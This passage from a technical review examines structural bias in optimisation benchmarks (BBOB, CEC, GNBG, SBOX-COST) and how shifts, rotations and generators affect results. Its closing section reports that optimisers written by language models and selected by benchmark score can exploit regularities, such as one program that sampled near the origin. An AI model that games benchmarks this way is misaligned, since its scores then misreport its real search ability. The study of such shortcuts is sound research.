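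The results of teaching-learning-based optimisation depend heavily on where the optimum lies, even though its rank against the other four algorithms barely changed after the shift. Its total error, scaled function by function, grew about 60-fold, compared with about 1.6-fold for differential evolution. Its stable rank therefore only seems to contradict Kůdela's finding.

The competition's own entries were also sensitive to the shift. APGSK-IMODE, a hybrid of gaining-sharing knowledge and differential evolution, won the unshifted part of the competition. With 20 variables, it came first or joint first among nine entries on all four unshifted versions, but between fourth and sixth on the shifted ones. NL-SHADE-RSP, a descendant of L-SHADE, came fourth or fifth without a shift and first or second with one. Novák and colleagues list NL-SHADE-RSP as the winner for 2021 and APGSK-IMODE as third.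 The change in an entry's results doesn't measure bias alone. Because the suite includes blends of several functions, removing the shift may also have made some functions easier even for an unbiased algorithm.

The design works well for diagnosis but poorly as a total score, because four of the eight versions have no shift and an overall score therefore gives half its weight to functions that reward algorithms for favouring the origin. Each problem also has only one shift vector and one rotation matrix, so the risk of tuning to them is unchanged.

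### Reporting the results

A report should give the scores on both the original and transformed functions, using the same program, settings and evaluation budget. The transformed score measures how well the optimiser searches, and the gap between the scores measures how much it relied on the original layout. To identify the cause of the gap, the experimenter should apply the shift and the rotation separately as well as together, and rotate each function about its own optimum.

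Standard BBOB has both rotated and unrotated versions of some functions but no centred versions, so its results can't be used to measure how much an optimiser would have gained from a central optimum. Some newer software makes this comparison possible. bbob-jax's *API Reference* describes a version of BBOB with random instances, each reproducible from a key, and the same functions without random shifts or rotations.

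The errors must also be on the same scale. The benchmarking software of Doerr and colleagues can multiply function values by one constant and add another, so an error of 1 on the base function may appear as an error of 5 on an instance. Its log files store both the original and the transformed values, and the comparison should use the original ones.

An average over instances needs a measure of spread, preferably one that separates differences between instances from differences between runs. A plot with one mark per instance is a simple way to do this, and it shows when an optimiser does well on twelve instances but fails on three. Competing optimisers should run on the same instances so that the experimenter can subtract their results instance by instance. This removes the difficulty that both faced and makes the comparison clearer.

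Experimenters should settle the number of instances before the experiment. For problems with two objectives, Brockhoff and colleagues warn that too few instances make the statistics unreliable, while with enough instances even the tiniest difference becomes statistically significant. They suggest between 9 and 19 as a compromise. A larger number does no harm if the report gives the size of the difference as well as its significance.

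Final testing requires instances that were not used in development. A developer might tune on instances 1 to 15, freeze the program, and only then generate instances 1,001 to 1,015. For a CEC problem, the equivalent is to draw a new shift vector and rotation matrix. If the results are disappointing and the developer changes the program, those instances have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones. The report should state the instance numbers and the software version, so that others can repeat the test or draw further instances.

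Some programs measure features of a function and predict which optimiser will suit it best. Researchers often train such a program on some BBOB instances and test it on other instances of the same functions. In *MA-BBOB*, Vermetten, Ye and colleagues (2023) warn that this probably overestimates the program's performance, because instances of the same function are so similar.

One generator blends BBOB functions in random proportions, with 3.6 of the 24 contributing on average, and places the optimum anywhere in the search domain. An algorithm selector trained only on the original BBOB functions performed poorly on 1,000 of these blends. Testing an optimiser on new instances of the same functions can therefore show that it has not merely adapted to particular locations and orientations, but claims about unfamiliar kinds of function require tests on new functions.

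## Why the centre remains a good first guess after randomisation

A random shift moves the optimum away from the centre of the box, so a program that evaluates only the midpoint no longer finds it. The midpoint is still usually a better guess than a random point, increasingly so as the number of variables grows. An optimiser that favours the centre can therefore keep part of its advantage on randomised instances.

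### Distances in a box with many variables

Suppose that each variable runs from −1 to 1 and that each coordinate $s_i$ of the optimum is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The average of $s_i^2$ is then 1/3, so with $n$ variables the mean squared distance from the centre to the optimum is $n/3$. A random point $x$ from the same box adds its own scatter to that of the optimum:

$$\mathrm{E}\,(x_i-s_i)^2=\mathrm{E}\,x_i^2+\mathrm{E}\,s_i^2=\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

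Its mean squared distance is $2n/3$, twice that of the centre.

With one variable ranging from −1 to 1, a random point still has a fair chance of being closer to the optimum than the centre is. If the optimum is at 0.3, every point between 0 and 0.6 is closer, which is 30 per cent of the range. If the optimum is above 0.5, every point between 0 and 1 is closer, which is half the range. Averaged over all positions of the optimum, the random point is closer with probability 3/8.

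With more variables, good and bad luck in the separate coordinates tend to cancel. The random point is closer only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^2-2x_is_i\right)<0$$

Each term has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 8/15. For 30 variables, the sum has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so it must fall 2.5 standard deviations below its mean. The normal approximation gives this a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Correcting for the sum's slight skew lowers this to about 0.35 per cent.

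On the Sphere function, the error is the squared distance to the optimum, so the centre has an average error of 10 and a random point has an average error of 20. If the optimum is a typical distance from the centre, random search needs roughly 200 points for an even chance of finding a better point than the centre. Starting at the centre is therefore a large advantage with a budget of 200 evaluations. It hardly matters with 50,000, because a good optimiser can then reduce the error to almost nothing from either start.

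Rotating or stretching the bowl leaves a random point's average error at twice the centre's, but stretching makes the result of a single comparison less certain. On an ellipsoid with 30 variables and a condition number of a million, a few variables account for most of the error, and a random point beats the centre roughly one time in six.

The centre's advantage comes from the function's curvature. On any convex function, meaning one that never curves downwards, the value at the average of several points is at most the average of their values. The centre's value is therefore no worse than the average value of random points, wherever the optimum lies. On a straight slope the two are equal, and half of all random points beat the centre.

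Ripples reduce the centre's advantage over a random point. For the 30-variable Rastrigin function in a box from −5 to 5, with each coordinate of the optimum uniform between −4 and 4, the bowl contributes an average of 160 to the error at the centre and 410 at a random point. The ripple adds an average of 300 to both, so the average error at a random point is about 1.5 times that at the centre, compared with 2.6 times for the bowl alone.

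### Centre-biased optimisers on BBOB and CEC functions

*An Investigation of Inherent Structural Bias in Established Benchmark Sets* (Ibehej, Tzanetos and colleagues, 2025) derives the advantage of evaluating the centre over random search for functions that resemble a sum of squares. It then measures how well this works on functions from BBOB, CEC 2014 and CEC 2017.

They also ran four variants of differential evolution that differed only in how they handled points outside the box, which gave the variants different structural biases. On BBOB, the centre-biased variants had a substantial advantage, especially with many variables and few evaluations. This advantage was much weaker on the chosen CEC functions.

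This pattern fits the distance calculation, in which the advantage grows with the number of variables and matters most before the search has learned much. The repair rule probably also acts most often early in a run, while the population is still spread across the box.

Ibehej and colleagues attribute the result on BBOB to the suite's heavy reliance on functions resembling a sum of squares and to the way it places its optima. Comparing existing suites cannot show how much each factor contributes. The CEC suites' use of a single fixed shift is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because with 30 variables one random shift already puts the optimum at close to the average distance from the centre.

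### Where BBOB places its optima

BBOB's search domain runs from −5 to 5 in each variable, but most of its optima lie between −4 and 4. Several functions have their own rules for placing the optimum, which *Function definitions* gives as formulas. The last column below is the root mean square of the optimum's coordinates, a measure of its distance from the centre per variable. It would be 2.89 for an optimum drawn uniformly from the whole domain.

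| Function | Position of the optimum | Distance per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Most functions | Each coordinate uniform between −4 and 4 | 2.31 |
| f5, linear slope | A random corner of the box | 5 |
| f8, Rosenbrock | Each coordinate between −3 and 3 | At most 3 |
| f9 and f19, rotated Rosenbrock and a rippled relative | Fixed distance from the centre, random direction | 0.5, for up to 64 variables |
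| f20, Schwefel | Each coordinate +2.10 or −2.10 | 2.10 |
| f22, a landscape of 21 peaks | Each coordinate uniform between −3.92 and 3.92 | 2.26 |
| f24, two rippled funnels | Each coordinate +1.25 or −1.25 | 1.25 |

The functions f9 and f19 have no random shift, and their optima lie remarkably close to the centre. For up to 64 variables, they rotate the submitted point, add 0.5 to every coordinate and apply a formula whose minimum lies where every coordinate is 1. The rotated optimum is therefore 0.5 in every coordinate. Rotation does not change distances, so the optimum is always $\sqrt n/2$ from the centre. With more than 64 variables, a scaling factor keeps the distance at 4.

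On f9 with 30 variables, the midpoint has an error of 188.5, while a random point averages roughly 600,000. A search that starts at the midpoint skips the steep descent into Rosenbrock's curved valley, but it still has the hard part left, which is following the valley to the end.

Only f5 has its optimum on the bounds, and for that function the centre is exactly an average point. In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) averaged function values over 500 instances of each function and found that the suite overall is clearly skewed towards the centre.

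In *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems*, Vermetten, López-Ibáñez and colleagues (2023) call the empty rim around BBOB's optima unrealistically wide. With 10 variables, the rim contains almost 90 per cent of the box's volume. This percentage overstates the rim's effect, because a point counts as part of the rim if even one coordinate lies beyond ±4. On Sphere with 30 variables, the centre's average error is 160 with BBOB's placement and would be 250 if the optima were spread over the whole box. A random point's average error would rise from 410 to 500. Removing the rim would therefore reduce the centre's advantage over a random point from a factor of 2.6 to 2.

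The study uses SBOX-COST, a version of BBOB that draws most optima from the whole box and returns an infinite value for every point outside it. It keeps the original placement for f4, f5, f8, f9, f19, f20 and f24, which include the functions with the most central optima.

*Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) reports that the best CMA-ES configurations on BBOB were almost always centre-biased, and suggests that the placement of the optima might explain why CMA-ES often outperforms other methods there. However, the best configurations of differential evolution were often biased towards the bounds, so a configuration can do well on BBOB without favouring the centre.

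### The case for sampling near the centre

*Toward Effective Initialization for Large-Scale Search Spaces* (Rahnamayan and Wang, 2009) argues that an optimiser with no knowledge of the optimum's location should concentrate its first population near the centre of the search space. Rahnamayan and Wang compared the centre with random points in a million simulated trials for each setting. Above 30 variables, the centre was almost always closer than a random point to a randomly placed optimum.

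They also considered optima on the edge of the box. If the optimum is in the middle of one face, the centre is closer to it than a random point is with probability 0.61 for two variables and 0.96 for six. Their calculation for a corner is exact only for two variables, but the centre is also usually closer when there are more. For 30 variables, the centre is far from every corner, but a normal approximation gives a probability of 0.94 that a random point is even farther from a given corner.

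Rahnamayan and Wang then generated first populations for seven randomly shifted functions from the CEC 2008 competition, with 50, 500 and 1,000 variables. Each population had 1,000 points per variable. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly across each variable's range, gave almost the same function values as random sampling. Concentrating the points near the centre gave better values. With 1,000 variables, sampling only the central fifth of each range beat a bell-shaped distribution on all seven functions.

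These experiments compared the starting populations without running an optimiser from them, so they don't show that the final results would be better. A narrow population might have to use evaluations to spread out before it could reach a distant optimum.

Theory supports the basic claim for a different distribution of optima. *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* (Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues, 2019) considers an optimum drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and an optimiser that must choose all its points in advance. It proves that, for a large number of variables, the middle point is typically closer to the optimum than the best of many points drawn from the same distribution. Random points do better only if their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper's bound on that number grows by roughly 10 per cent for each added variable.

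Meunier, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Variance Reduction for Better Sampling in Continuous Domains*, improved on the single middle point. They recommend a bell-shaped distribution around the centre that is narrower than the distribution of the optimum. If the optimum has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the recommended standard deviation for $N$ points is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

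as long as this is below 1. A little scatter costs each point only a little, and the best of many points is likely to have moved in a useful direction. With 100 variables and 1,000 points, $\sigma$ is about 0.26.

The table gives their average errors on Sphere, divided by the number of variables. The middle point alone would score 1.

| Variables | Points | Same spread as the optimum | Recommended narrower spread |
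|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.66 | 0.98 |

With 100 variables, even the best of 1,000 ordinary samples is worse on average than the middle point. The narrower distribution does better than the middle point in every row, but with 500 variables its gain is only 2 per cent. Meunier and colleagues also found that starting differential evolution and Bayesian optimisation from their distribution helped, so its usefulness is not limited to searches that choose every point in advance.

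### A starting point and a permanent pull

This advice is compatible with Hansen and colleagues' criticism of built-in assumptions about the optimum's location. They exempt the starting point from that criticism, and Rahnamayan and Wang's main proposal concerns the initial population. A central start can therefore be sound even though a rule that keeps drawing the search towards the centre is not.

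Moving towards the centre helps most early in a run. On Sphere with 30 variables between −1 and 1 and an optimum at a typical distance from the centre, a random starting point has an average error of 20. Moving it 10 per cent of the way to the centre reduces this to about 18.1, but the same move applied to the optimum raises the error from 0 to 0.1. For a point displaced from the optimum in a random direction, the move stops helping once the error is below about 0.5. An optimiser that repeats the move throughout the run will therefore keep undoing its progress near the end.

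The first guess should matter less as the algorithm evaluates more points. CMA-ES, for example, can centre its initial distribution on the midpoint, then move it towards better candidates. The starting point can still affect the final result if the budget is small or the function has many local minima. One CMA-ES program in Xu and colleagues' study performed worse without its central start.

A central start also leaves more room in every direction. Vermetten and colleagues compared central and random starts for CMA-ES on SBOX-COST. With 20 variables and no rule for repairing points outside the box, the random start did much worse. In some runs almost every point fell outside the box, where all values were infinite and the search had nothing to guide it. Starting at the centre reduced the problem, but clipping points to the bounds worked better. Some of the benefit of a central start may therefore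 come from avoiding the bounds, and a good repair rule can provide that benefit too.

Unbiased optimisers can also benefit from a central optimum. In the CMA-ES experiments with two variables, van Stein and colleagues found that every type of configuration performed best with a central optimum, whatever its bias. Better results on centred functions are therefore weak evidence that an optimiser is always biased towards the centre, unless the difference is very large.

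A single evaluation of the midpoint can produce even a very large difference without biasing the rest of the search. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving every optimiser the same starting points and varying their location. Any benefit from the start should move with those points and usually shrink as the budget grows, while a permanent bias should keep favouring the same region wherever the run begins.

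### Where optima lie in real problems

Whether to evaluate more points near the centre after a first guess there depends on how people choose the bounds. *BOCK* (2018), which proposes a Bayesian optimisation method, calls it a standard assumption in that field that the optimum lies near the centre, because users set up the search space with this in mind. An engineer who expects the best wall thickness to be about 6 millimetres might search from 2 to 10. The centre is then the engineer's own estimate, so it is reasonable to evaluate more points near it.

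Cauwet and colleagues observe that experts often give a correct range for most variables but get a few wrong, and the best values for those few are extreme. They tested sampling methods on practical problems with 10 to 120 variables and no known distribution of optima. The most successful methods often placed extra points near the bounds. Combining this with a moderate concentration towards the centre worked well when the experimenters had made a reasonable effort to scale the problem, but concentrating on the centre did not make sense when they hadn't.

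Other benchmarks taken from applications also have optima at or near the boundary. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, report that the best solutions to two popular problems, with 124 and 180 variables, have a large share of their variables at or near the bounds. *Handling boundary constraints for numerical optimization by particle swarm* examines four small engineering design problems. The optimum lies on the boundary for the speed reducer and close to it for the welded beam and the tension spring.

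The speed reducer also shows how much the wrong repair rule can worsen results. Its lowest possible value is 2,994.47. Over 500 runs, a particle swarm averaged 3,100.73 when it redrew out-of-bounds coordinates at random, 3,060.91 when it placed them on the boundary, and 2,994.50 when it treated the search box as repeating endlessly in every direction. Random redrawing returns points to the centre on average, which is unhelpful when the optimum is on the boundary. Placing points on the boundary was also unreliable, because the swarm often got trapped there.

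A different kind of boundary separates designs that work from designs that fail. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, found the optimum on this boundary in all the real-world benchmark problems they analysed. They give the example of an aeroplane wing, which a designer makes lighter until removing more weight would break it. This boundary can run through the middle of the search box, so the optimum may still be near the centre, but the centre itself may be a design that fails and returns no useful value.

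None of these studies surveys a representative sample of real problems, so they cannot show how often optima lie near the bounds. Such optima are also a stronger argument against a permanent pull towards the centre than against starting there, because even a corner is usually closer to the centre than to a random point.

The location of the centre also depends on the scale. In one test, Cauwet and colleagues tuned a neural network's learning rate, which controls the size of its training steps, between 0.00001 and 0.1. The midpoint is about 0.05 on a linear scale and 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. Someone who knows nothing about the best learning rate has no neutral way to choose between these scales, so choosing one already involves judging which values are plausible.

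## How transformations change the problem as well as its position

Shifting a function inside a fixed search box also changes which part of the function the box contains. Some local minima leave on one side and others enter on the opposite side. The shifted problem may therefore be harder or easier than the original, even for an optimiser that favours no region.

The two-variable Rastrigin function has 121 local minima in the usual box from −5.12 to 5.12. Shifting the function by 4 in each variable puts the optimum near a corner. The box still contains 121 minima, but only 49 of them were inside it before the shift. The other 72 come from farther up the underlying bowl.

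| | Optimum at (0, 0) | Optimum at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of a random point | 37 | 69 |
| Error at the bottom of the worst pit | 50 | 161 |
| Pits to cross per variable from the farthest corner | 5 | 9 |
| Chance that a random point lies in the optimum's own pit | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |

The effect on difficulty depends on the optimiser. A method that starts at random points and moves downhill from each has the same chance of success as before, but one that moves down the bowl from pit to pit may have to travel almost twice as far.

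Rotating the original function by 45 degrees about its optimum moves 24 local minima out of the box and 16 new ones into its corners, leaving 113.

Shifting Schwefel 2.26 can change which point is the global minimum. Outside its usual search box, the function has a minimum near −559 in each variable, where its value is about 138 lower per variable than at the official optimum. Shifting the function 60 units to the right brings this minimum into the box, where it replaces the official optimum as the lowest point. Kůdela's test shifts the function to the left, which avoids the problem.

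*From benchmarking optimization heuristics to dynamic algorithm configuration* (Vermetten, 2025) explains that BBOB's designers restricted where the optima of several functions can lie, to keep the features that make these functions challenging inside the search box.

### Describing a function with numbers

Landscape features are numbers, calculated from a sample of evaluated points, that describe a function's shape. One measures how lopsided the distribution of function values is. Others measure how well a flat or curved surface fits the values, or how close together the best points lie. Programs that choose an optimiser for a new problem often rely on these features.

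Features can change a great deal even when a function's shape does not. Suppose Sphere has its optimum at $s$ in every coordinate of a box from −5 to 5. The share of the variation in its values that a flat, tilted surface can explain is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+5/3}$$

A linear fit explains none of the function's variation when the optimum is at the centre, because the function rises equally on all sides. When the optimum is at 4, the fit explains 91 per cent of the variation, because most of the box lies on one side of the bowl. A program that uses only this measure could misclassify the second version as a nearly straight slope.

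### Five hundred instances of each BBOB function

Long and colleagues measured 65 features on 500 instances of each BBOB function, with 5 and 20 variables. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 points and used the same ones for every instance, so any difference had to come from the function values. For each feature, they compared all 124,750 pairs of instances with a statistical test at the 1 per cent level, corrected for the number of tests.

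With five variables, many features differed between instances of the same function, even for Sphere, where only the location of the optimum and the added constant change. Four functions showed no difference: the linear slope (f5), Weierstrass (f16), Katsuura (f23) and the two rippled funnels (f24). With 20 variables the differences were smaller, and instances of f9, f19 and f20 also barely differed.

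The way BBOB builds these functions probably explains most of the exceptions. On f5, f9, f19, f20 and f24, the optimum is always at the same distance from the centre. Weierstrass and Katsuura are rugged and repetitive, so one part of each function looks much like another.

A statistically detectable difference can still be small. When Long and colleagues projected the features onto a two-dimensional map, most instances of a function lay close together, although there were outliers, especially with five variables. They also found no evidence that instances 1 to 5, which many researchers use, are less representative than others.

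Next, they ran eight optimisers 50 times on each five-variable instance, a total of 4.8 million runs, and compared the errors after 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. Only random search performed almost equally well on all instances of a function. On Sphere, for example, random search's result depends mainly on how many points land near the optimum, and that number hardly changes between instances unless the optimum is close to a bound.

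Seven of the eight optimisers had stable results on f5, f19, f20, f23 and f24, which are largely the same functions that have stable features. The exception was SPSA, which estimates slopes from random perturbations. Its performance varied between instances even on Sphere, and earlier tests had found clear structural bias in it.

Differential evolution and DiagonalCMA, a variant of CMA-ES, performed differently on different instances of f12, a function shaped like a long, narrow, bent valley. Long and colleagues had expected both algorithms to be invariant, and suggest that the fixed box and the starting points caused the differences. The valley's direction also changes from one instance to the next, and this alone is at least as plausible an explanation, because neither algorithm is rotation-invariant. DiagonalCMA does not model relations between variables, and differential evolution with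 ordinary crossover depends on the coordinate axes.

Long and colleagues did not establish a clear link between differences in features and differences in performance. A changed feature is therefore a reason to check whether difficulty has changed, but does not show that it has.

### Five kinds of transformation on CEC 2022

In *Impact of Spatial Transformations on Exploratory and Deep-Learning Based Landscape Features*, Yin, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) examined the transformations separately. They used the CEC 2022 problems with 10 variables, each ranging from −100 to 100. They first moved every optimum to the centre, then made 341 versions of each problem, including the untransformed one. For each version, they calculated 55 features from 1,000 sampled points and repeated the sampling 100 times.

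| Transformation | Versions | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each variable by a random amount, up to a limit between 1 and 100 | 100 | Most unchanged at the smallest limits, almost all changed at larger ones |
| Stretch or shrink the function, by a factor of up to 8 | 60 | Significant changes on some problems even at 7 per cent |
| Rotate the function | 100 | Severe on several problems built from more than one function |
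| Add a constant to the function values | 20 | At most one feature changed |
| Multiply the function values | 60 | Up to eight features changed |

Changes to the search space had much larger effects than changes to the function values. The effect of a shift grew steadily with its size, but Yin and colleagues found no clear relation between the effect of a rotation and their measure of its size.

The study didn't run any optimisers, and some of the changes in features have no bearing on difficulty. For example, adding a constant to every value changed only one feature, the average height of a fitted flat surface. That height must change when every value rises by 500, but an optimiser that only ranks its candidates behaves exactly as before.

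The measured effect of a transformation also depends on which features describe the problem. Yin and colleagues also described the problems with DoE2Vec, a neural network that turns a sample of function values into 32 numbers. Changes in the function values hardly affected these numbers, and on three problems shifts had no effect either. The problems most affected by rotation also differed between DoE2Vec and the conventional features.

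### Separating a biased optimiser from a harder problem

An optimiser's errors may grow after a shift because the optimiser favours the old location, because the shifted problem is harder, or both. Kůdela's test limits the second effect by using a fairly small shift. On the Sphere function, this shift raises the average error of a random point by 12 per cent. Moving the optimum to 80 in every coordinate in the same box would almost triple the original error.

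An unbiased optimiser, run on both versions of the problem, can serve as a control. Dividing the tested optimiser's shift ratio by the control's roughly corrects for the change in difficulty. On the CEC 2021 functions, the total error of teaching-learning-based optimisation grows 60-fold. Using differential evolution as the control reduces this to about 38-fold, so a change in difficulty explains little of the increase. In Kůdela's test the correction makes little difference, because L-SHADE's score is close to 1.

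The control algorithm has to be sensitive to the same kind of difficulty as the algorithm being tested. On the shifted Rastrigin function, a method that searches downhill from random points would perform the same as before, although the problem had become harder for a method that follows the function's overall bowl shape. A control that completely solves both the original and shifted versions is also uninformative. Several controls that search in different ways are therefore safer than one.

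Very small shifts leave the problem almost unchanged. Moving the 30-variable Sphere function by 1 in each coordinate, in a box from −100 to 100, raises the average error of a random point from 100,000 to 100,030. The error of the program that evaluates only the midpoint rises from 0 to 30. An optimiser that depends on the exact centre should therefore get worse with the first small shift, whereas if shifting makes the problem harder, errors should rise gradually, including those of the controls. A weak bias towards a broad central region would hardly show after such a small shift, so the experimenter also needs larger ones.

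Some transformations, such as reversing a variable in a symmetric box or swapping two variables with the same bounds, leave the difficulty unchanged because they map the box onto itself. Any reliable change in performance must then come from the optimiser. These tests can reveal a bias towards one corner or one variable, but not towards the centre, because the centre does not move. Moving the box together with the function also keeps the problem the same, and it can reveal a bias towards the origin.

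With many random instances, an experimenter can plot each optimiser's error against the distance between the optimum and the centre. If the tested optimiser's error rises much more steeply than the controls' errors, bias is the likely cause. The comparison should cover several functions. In *MA-BBOB*, Vermetten and colleagues found that COBYLA, which fits simple linear models to evaluated points, was very stable across instances of Sphere but became much more sensitive to the instance as they blended in more of another function.

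### Strict bounds and optima near them

SBOX-COST, the version of BBOB with strict bounds, returns infinity for points outside the box, whereas ordinary BBOB returns normal values there. On BBOB's linear slope, CMA-ES can take ever larger steps downhill until it passes the correct corner, and any point beyond that corner counts as a solution. SBOX-COST removes this shortcut, which is unrelated to the centre. Vermetten and colleagues found that CMA-ES without a repair rule solved the function easily on BBOB, but on SBOX-COST its step size shrank at first and then varied widely.

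Spreading optima over the whole box makes the rule for repairing out-of-bounds points more important. *Patterns of Convergence and Bound Constraint Violation in Differential Evolution* (2023) suggests that such rules have only a passing effect on BBOB, because the search soon moves away from the bounds. On SBOX-COST, the optimum of a 30-variable problem has a 45 per cent chance of lying within 0.1 of a bound in at least one variable. Rules that place points on or near the bounds may therefore perform better on this suite. Regularities also remain in the functions that keep BBOB's placement. For example, the optima of f4 form a lopsided pattern because its formula treats odd and even coordinates differently.

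### Blends of existing functions

In its simplest version, MA-BBOB lines up the optima of two BBOB functions and combines their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ at each point:

$$e=e_1^{\alpha}\,e_2^{1-\alpha}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the errors are 100 and 0.01 and the weight is 0.5, the blended error is 1. An ordinary average would be about 50, so the function with the larger values would dominate. The full generator can blend more than two functions, and it rescales the logarithms of their errors to similar ranges before blending them.

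Placing the optimum anywhere in the box removes BBOB's bias towards the centre but can push important parts of a function outside the box. Some functions also rise exponentially outside their usual box, and after the move these steep regions can fill much of the search space. Vermetten and colleagues found that moving the optima made many functions lose their distinctive features. They therefore advise treating two blends of functions with the same weights but different optima as different problems, not as instances of one problem.

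Blending introduces its own regularity. MA-BBOB subtracts BBOB's random constants before blending, so the lowest value of every blended function is practically zero. A program could use this to decide when to stop searching or restart.

### Generators with adjustable features

Other generators build functions from scratch. *Software for Generation of Classes of Test Functions* (Gaviano, Kvasov and colleagues, 2011) describes GKLS, which starts with a smooth bowl and adds pits to it. The user sets five quantities: the number of variables, the number of local minima, the lowest value, the radius of the deepest pit and its distance from the bottom of the bowl. The software then creates 100 functions with these settings and randomly positioned pits. It never puts the optimum at the bottom of the bowl, because that would make the function too simple.

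An algorithm can exploit the fixed distance. Outside the pits, the function is an exact bowl, so with two variables, an algorithm can calculate where the bottom of the bowl lies from three evaluations there. Under the default settings, the deepest pit has a radius of 1/3, and its centre lies on a circle of radius 2/3 around the bottom of the bowl. Seven evenly spaced points on the circle are enough to hit the pit, or a few more if part of the circle is outside the box. About ten evaluations can therefore locate the right pit on a function designed to test global search. With more variables, this method needs many more evaluations, because the circle becomes a high-dimensional sphere.

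GNBG, a more recent generator, combines several bowls and uses whichever is lowest at each point. Gandomi, Omidvar and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized and Configurable Benchmark Generator for Continuous Unconstrained Numerical Optimization*, define its functions as

$$f(x)=\min_k\left\{\sigma_k+\left(z_k^{\top}H_kz_k\right)^{\lambda_k}\right\},\qquad z_k=T_k\big(R_k(x-m_k)\big)$$

Bowl $k$ has its centre at $m_k$ and a lowest value of $\sigma_k$. The matrix $H_k$ stretches it, $R_k$ rotates it and $T_k$ adds ripples. The exponent $\lambda_k$ controls the steepness. A value of 1 gives an ordinary bowl, 0.5 gives straight sides, and smaller values give a sharp, narrow tip. An experimenter can vary one property, such as the condition number, without changing the others. The generator can also limit interactions to selected pairs of variables.

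Gandomi and colleagues say that test suites should avoid symmetric problems, which favour some ways of sampling, and optima on the bounds, which favour clipping. But their own suite of 24 ready-made problems also has regularities. Its box runs from −100 to 100, while the optima of the six single-valley problems lie between −80 and 80, leaving an empty rim of the same relative width as BBOB's. They also use a fixed random seed to place the optimum of every problem with a single bowl, so developers can tune their programs to that location, as with the CEC suites.

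In every GNBG function, the optimum lies exactly at the centre of one of the bowls, and the suite's problem files list all the centres. Naeem, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *ARES-LSHADE*, describe a competition entry that at first started local searches from those centres. It solved all 24 problems in early tests with small budgets. They removed this step because they decided it broke the rule that entrants must treat the problems as black boxes. The version they submitted succeeded in 510 of 744 runs and never solved six of the problems.

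*GNBG-C* (2026) extends the generator to constrained problems and likewise publishes 24 instances with their seeds and known optima. New seeds protect against tuning to the published optima, but they would not remove a regularity in the formula, such as GNBG's rule that the optimum is always the centre of a bowl.

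## Optimisers written by language models and selected on benchmarks

A developer who tunes an optimiser by hand might try a few hundred versions on a benchmark. Software can now automate this work by having a large language model write optimisers, scoring them on the benchmark, and having the model rewrite the best ones.

*LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2024) describes one such system:

1. A prompt asks the model for a new optimiser in Python and includes random search as sample code.
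2. The system runs the program on the 24 BBOB functions with five variables. It uses three instances of each function, three runs per instance and 10,000 evaluations per run.
3. It averages the results into a single score. A program that crashes scores zero.
4. The next prompt contains the best program so far, its score, and the names and scores of all earlier programs. It ends with the instruction "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm".
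5. If the new program scores at least as well, it becomes the best so far. The cycle repeats 100 times.

Several of the resulting programs beat CMA-ES and differential evolution on BBOB with five variables. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), or EoH, works with a population of programs. In each generation, the model combines, modifies or simplifies existing programs in response to five kinds of prompt, and EoH keeps the best of the old and new ones. EoH was first used on problems such as packing items into bins, and van Stein and Bäck adapted it to BBOB for comparison.

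LLaMEA's score rewards speed as well as the final result. For one run it is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{u-\log_{10}e_i}{u+8}$$

where $B$ is the evaluation budget and $e_i$ is the lowest error after $i$ evaluations, limited to between $10^{-8}$ and $10^u$. LLaMEA sets $u$ to 2. A run whose error falls steadily on a logarithmic scale, from 100 at the start to $10^{-8}$ at the end, scores about 0.5. A run that starts at the optimum scores 1.

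Selection depends only on the benchmark score, so it does not distinguish a program that finds the optimum by searching from one that starts there by accident. If the benchmark has a regularity, repeated selection can produce code that relies on it. The number of variables may be an example. LLaMEA scored its programs only on problems with five variables, and 36 of the 45 programs that Xu and colleagues later collected from its runs work only with five.

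The model can also exploit information other than the score. Naeem and colleagues withheld the centres of the benchmark's bowls from their language model. Their competition entry did at first read those centres from the benchmark's files, but this shortcut arose in a local search stage developed outside the automated loop, so selection did not produce it. They did give the model some facts about each function's shape, and the operator it wrote uses CMA-ES only on rotated functions with a single bowl. They acknowledge that a strict judge might object to this.

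### A generated optimiser that sampled near the origin

Li, van Stein and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop in *LLaMEA-BO* to write Bayesian optimisers. Each program had only 100 evaluations on functions with five variables. Li and colleagues trained on only ten BBOB functions, partly to avoid those with optima near the centre.

Li and colleagues then tested the best programs on the full suite. One of them, TrustRegionAdaptiveTempBOv2, achieved very good values from its first evaluation on f9 and f19, whose optima always lie close to the centre. They concluded that the program could "basically 'cheat'" by sampling near the origin, and excluded both functions from the final comparison.

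Xu and colleagues call this the closest earlier observation to their own work. Neither function was in the training set, so the observation does not show that a benchmark produced a shortcut. Selection may still have favoured the behaviour indirectly, since a central point is a good first guess on most BBOB functions when the budget is small. The language model may equally have copied it from existing code.

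*BLADE* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmarking framework for machine-written optimisers, uses MA-BBOB and SBOX-COST because their optima are spread at random. This makes it harder for a program to succeed because it has a biased starting point or because the model has memorised a well-known function. BLADE also tests the finished programs on different instances from those used to select them. The protection is incomplete because SBOX-COST keeps the optima of f9 and f19 in the same places as in BBOB.

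### How many published programs are biased

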